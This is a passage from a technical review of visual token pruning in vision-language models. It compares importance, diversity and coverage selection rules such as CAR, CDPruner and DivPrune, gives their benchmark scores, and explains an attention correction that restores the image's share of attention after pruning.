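| [CLS] attention | 64 | 94.5% | 96.0% | 1.5 |
| | 32 | 90.5% | 93.9% | 3.4 |
| | 16 | 82.7% | 90.1% | 7.4 |

Both gains grow as the budget shrinks. If near-copies of one object take 20 places, a budget of 128 tokens still leaves 108 for the rest of the picture, but a budget of 32 leaves only 12. Each duplicate also displaces a token just below the cut-off, which is more valuable at rank 33 than at rank 129.

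At equal budgets, adding diversity improves results about a third as much when tokens are ranked by predicted attention as when they are ranked by [CLS] attention. Much of the difference comes from POPE. With 64 tokens, ranking by predicted attention scores 87.1 on POPE with or without diversity, while adding diversity to [CLS] attention raises the score from 76.8 to 85.3. POPE questions name the object to look for, so a ranking that uses the question can select that object's tokens directly. [CLS] attention doesn't use the question, so tokens have to be kept from across the image.

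Ranking by predicted attention even beats some methods designed to avoid redundancy. With 64 tokens, it reaches 96.9% on the six benchmarks of this test, compared with about 94.8% for CDPruner and 95.0% for MMTok, calculated from their scores in the same paper. However, CDPruner and MMTok need no training.

Huang and colleagues report a far larger gain for FastV's importance score, from 76.7% to 97.6% with 64 tokens. This gain is poor evidence about redundancy because the FastV baseline run appears to be faulty. It scores 51.1 on ScienceQA, well below the 63.1 that LLaVA-1.5-7B gets with no image. Penalizing similar tokens may also add to the gain by correcting some of FastV's position bias.

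On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Tan and colleagues added maximal marginal relevance to the scores of VisionSelector, another trained importance estimator. The relative score rose from 94.2% to 95.2% when a quarter of the tokens were kept, and from 85.4% to 86.5% when a tenth were kept. DivPrune, which selects for diversity, scored 89.3% and 76.1%, so a good importance score mattered far more than diversity on this model.

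The average gain is small, and the diversity penalty helped on some tasks but hurt on others. With a tenth of the tokens, it raised POPE from 82.7 to 85.4 and MMBench from 71.7 to 74.7. It lowered OCRBench from 55.5 to 53.9 and DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, from 87.0 to 86.0. As with DivPrune, avoiding similar patches probably breaks up text.

### Ten rules with the same score

Published methods differ in both their importance score and their selection rule, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. In the CAR paper, Jiang and colleagues tested ten selection rules with the same importance score, budget and token vectors. The score is the attention a patch receives in one head of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vision encoder. They chose the head by measuring, on a small sample, how closely the pruned model's output matched the unpruned model's.

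The table shows eight of the ten rules. It also includes three rows from the paper's other experiments: random selection, coverage with equal weights, and the location score for weighted coverage. The model kept about a tenth of its tokens. Every location score includes a correction to attention, explained below.

| Rule | Answering questions | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.2 | 38.2 |
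| Diversity alone (DivPrune) | 67.8 | 44.4 |
| Coverage, equal weights | 72.2 | 48.8 |
| Ranking with a similarity limit (AgilePruner) | 76.1 | 60.5 |
| Importance alone | 78.1 | 58.6 |
| Weighted determinant (CDPruner) | 78.1 | 59.5 |
| Maximal marginal relevance (IDPruner) | 78.4 | 59.1 |
| Importance × distance from the kept set (AnchorPrune) | 78.6 | 59.6 |
| Importance × newly covered area (SCOPE) | 78.4 | 62.1 |
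| Weighted coverage (CAR) | 78.7 | 62.1 |

Diversity alone is clearly the worst of the ten rules. Unweighted coverage does better, which is direct evidence that representing the full set of tokens is a more useful aim than spreading out the kept ones. Importance alone beats both by a wide margin, mostly because it does better on tasks that involve reading text. TextVQA, ChartQA and OCRBench account for about three quarters of its lead over unweighted coverage on questions, while on MMBench the two are only 0.3 points apart.

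When a rule already uses a good importance score, adding coverage gains 0.6 points on questions and 3.5 on location. CAR reports 66.4 on location for its own rule, but that version also treats tokens as less similar when they are far apart in the picture. Among the other rules, only D2Pruner does this, and it scores 61.4. Without this feature, CAR's rule ties with SCOPE. CAR's lead on location therefore comes from spatial coverage, which lowers its score on questions by 0.2 points.

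Changing the score matters more than changing the rule. CDPruner's selection rule averages 71.0 on these questions with its own relevance measure and 78.1 with CAR's score. These figures come from separate experiments, but the set-ups are comparable, because DivPrune, which uses no score, gets 67.9 in one and 67.8 in the other. The choice of attention head also matters. With the correction to attention, using the selected head instead of the average over all heads raised the results of weighted coverage from 78.5 to 79.3 on questions and from 54.8 to 62.5 on location. On Qwen3-VL-8B, weighting by the average over all heads lowered the question result from 67.5 to 67.0, while weighting by the selected head raised it to 70.6.

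### Restoring the image's share of attention

Better selection can't repair everything that pruning changes. Jiang and colleagues split the change in an attention layer's output into two parts:

*σ*(*v*_kept − *v*_image) + (*σ*′ − *σ*)(*v*_kept − *v*_text)

*σ* is the share of a text token's attention that goes to the image before pruning, and *σ*′ is the share afterwards. The three *v* terms are the attention-weighted averages of the values for the kept image tokens, all the image tokens and the text tokens. The first part is small if the kept tokens represent the image well. The second part comes from the image's loss of attention, described earlier.

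Suppose the exponentials of the attention scores add up to 60 for the image and 40 for the text, so the image gets 60% of the attention. If pruning leaves a tenth of the image's total, its share falls to 6/46, or 13%. CAR corrects this by adding log(*N*/*k*) to the score of every kept image token, where *N* is the original number of tokens and *k* is the number kept. If a tenth of the tokens are kept, this multiplies their exponentials by ten and restores the 60%. The correction overshoots if the kept tokens started with more than their proportional share. If they had held 12 of the 60, the image would end up with 75%.

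For questions, CAR instead uses the correction described earlier that depends on how many tokens each kept token represents, but caps it at log(*N*/*k*). The cap is needed because a dropped token usually received less attention than its representative, so counting it in full would give large uniform regions too much weight.

The uniform correction works with any selection rule. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy at locating objects over eight test sets, with about a tenth of the image tokens kept. The unpruned model scores 85.5.

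| Selection | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| FastV | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Pooling | 16.1 | 49.1 |
| Random | 18.8 | 38.6 |
| VisionZip | 19.2 | 39.5 |
| Coverage, equal weights | 20.1 | 50.0 |
| DivPrune | 22.0 | 44.4 |
| CAR | 26.8 | 66.8 |

Unweighted coverage seems barely better than random selection without the correction, but leads it by 11 points once the correction is applied. The correction also moves pooling from behind random selection to ahead of DivPrune. The loss of attention had hidden most of the benefit of representing the whole image, so earlier comparisons of pruning rules on this task may have understated that benefit.

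The correction doesn't help every model. It lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy by 0.4 points on location and 1.0 on questions. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller copy of the image that InternVL3.5 adds to its tiles, which already supplies much of the content the tiles lose.
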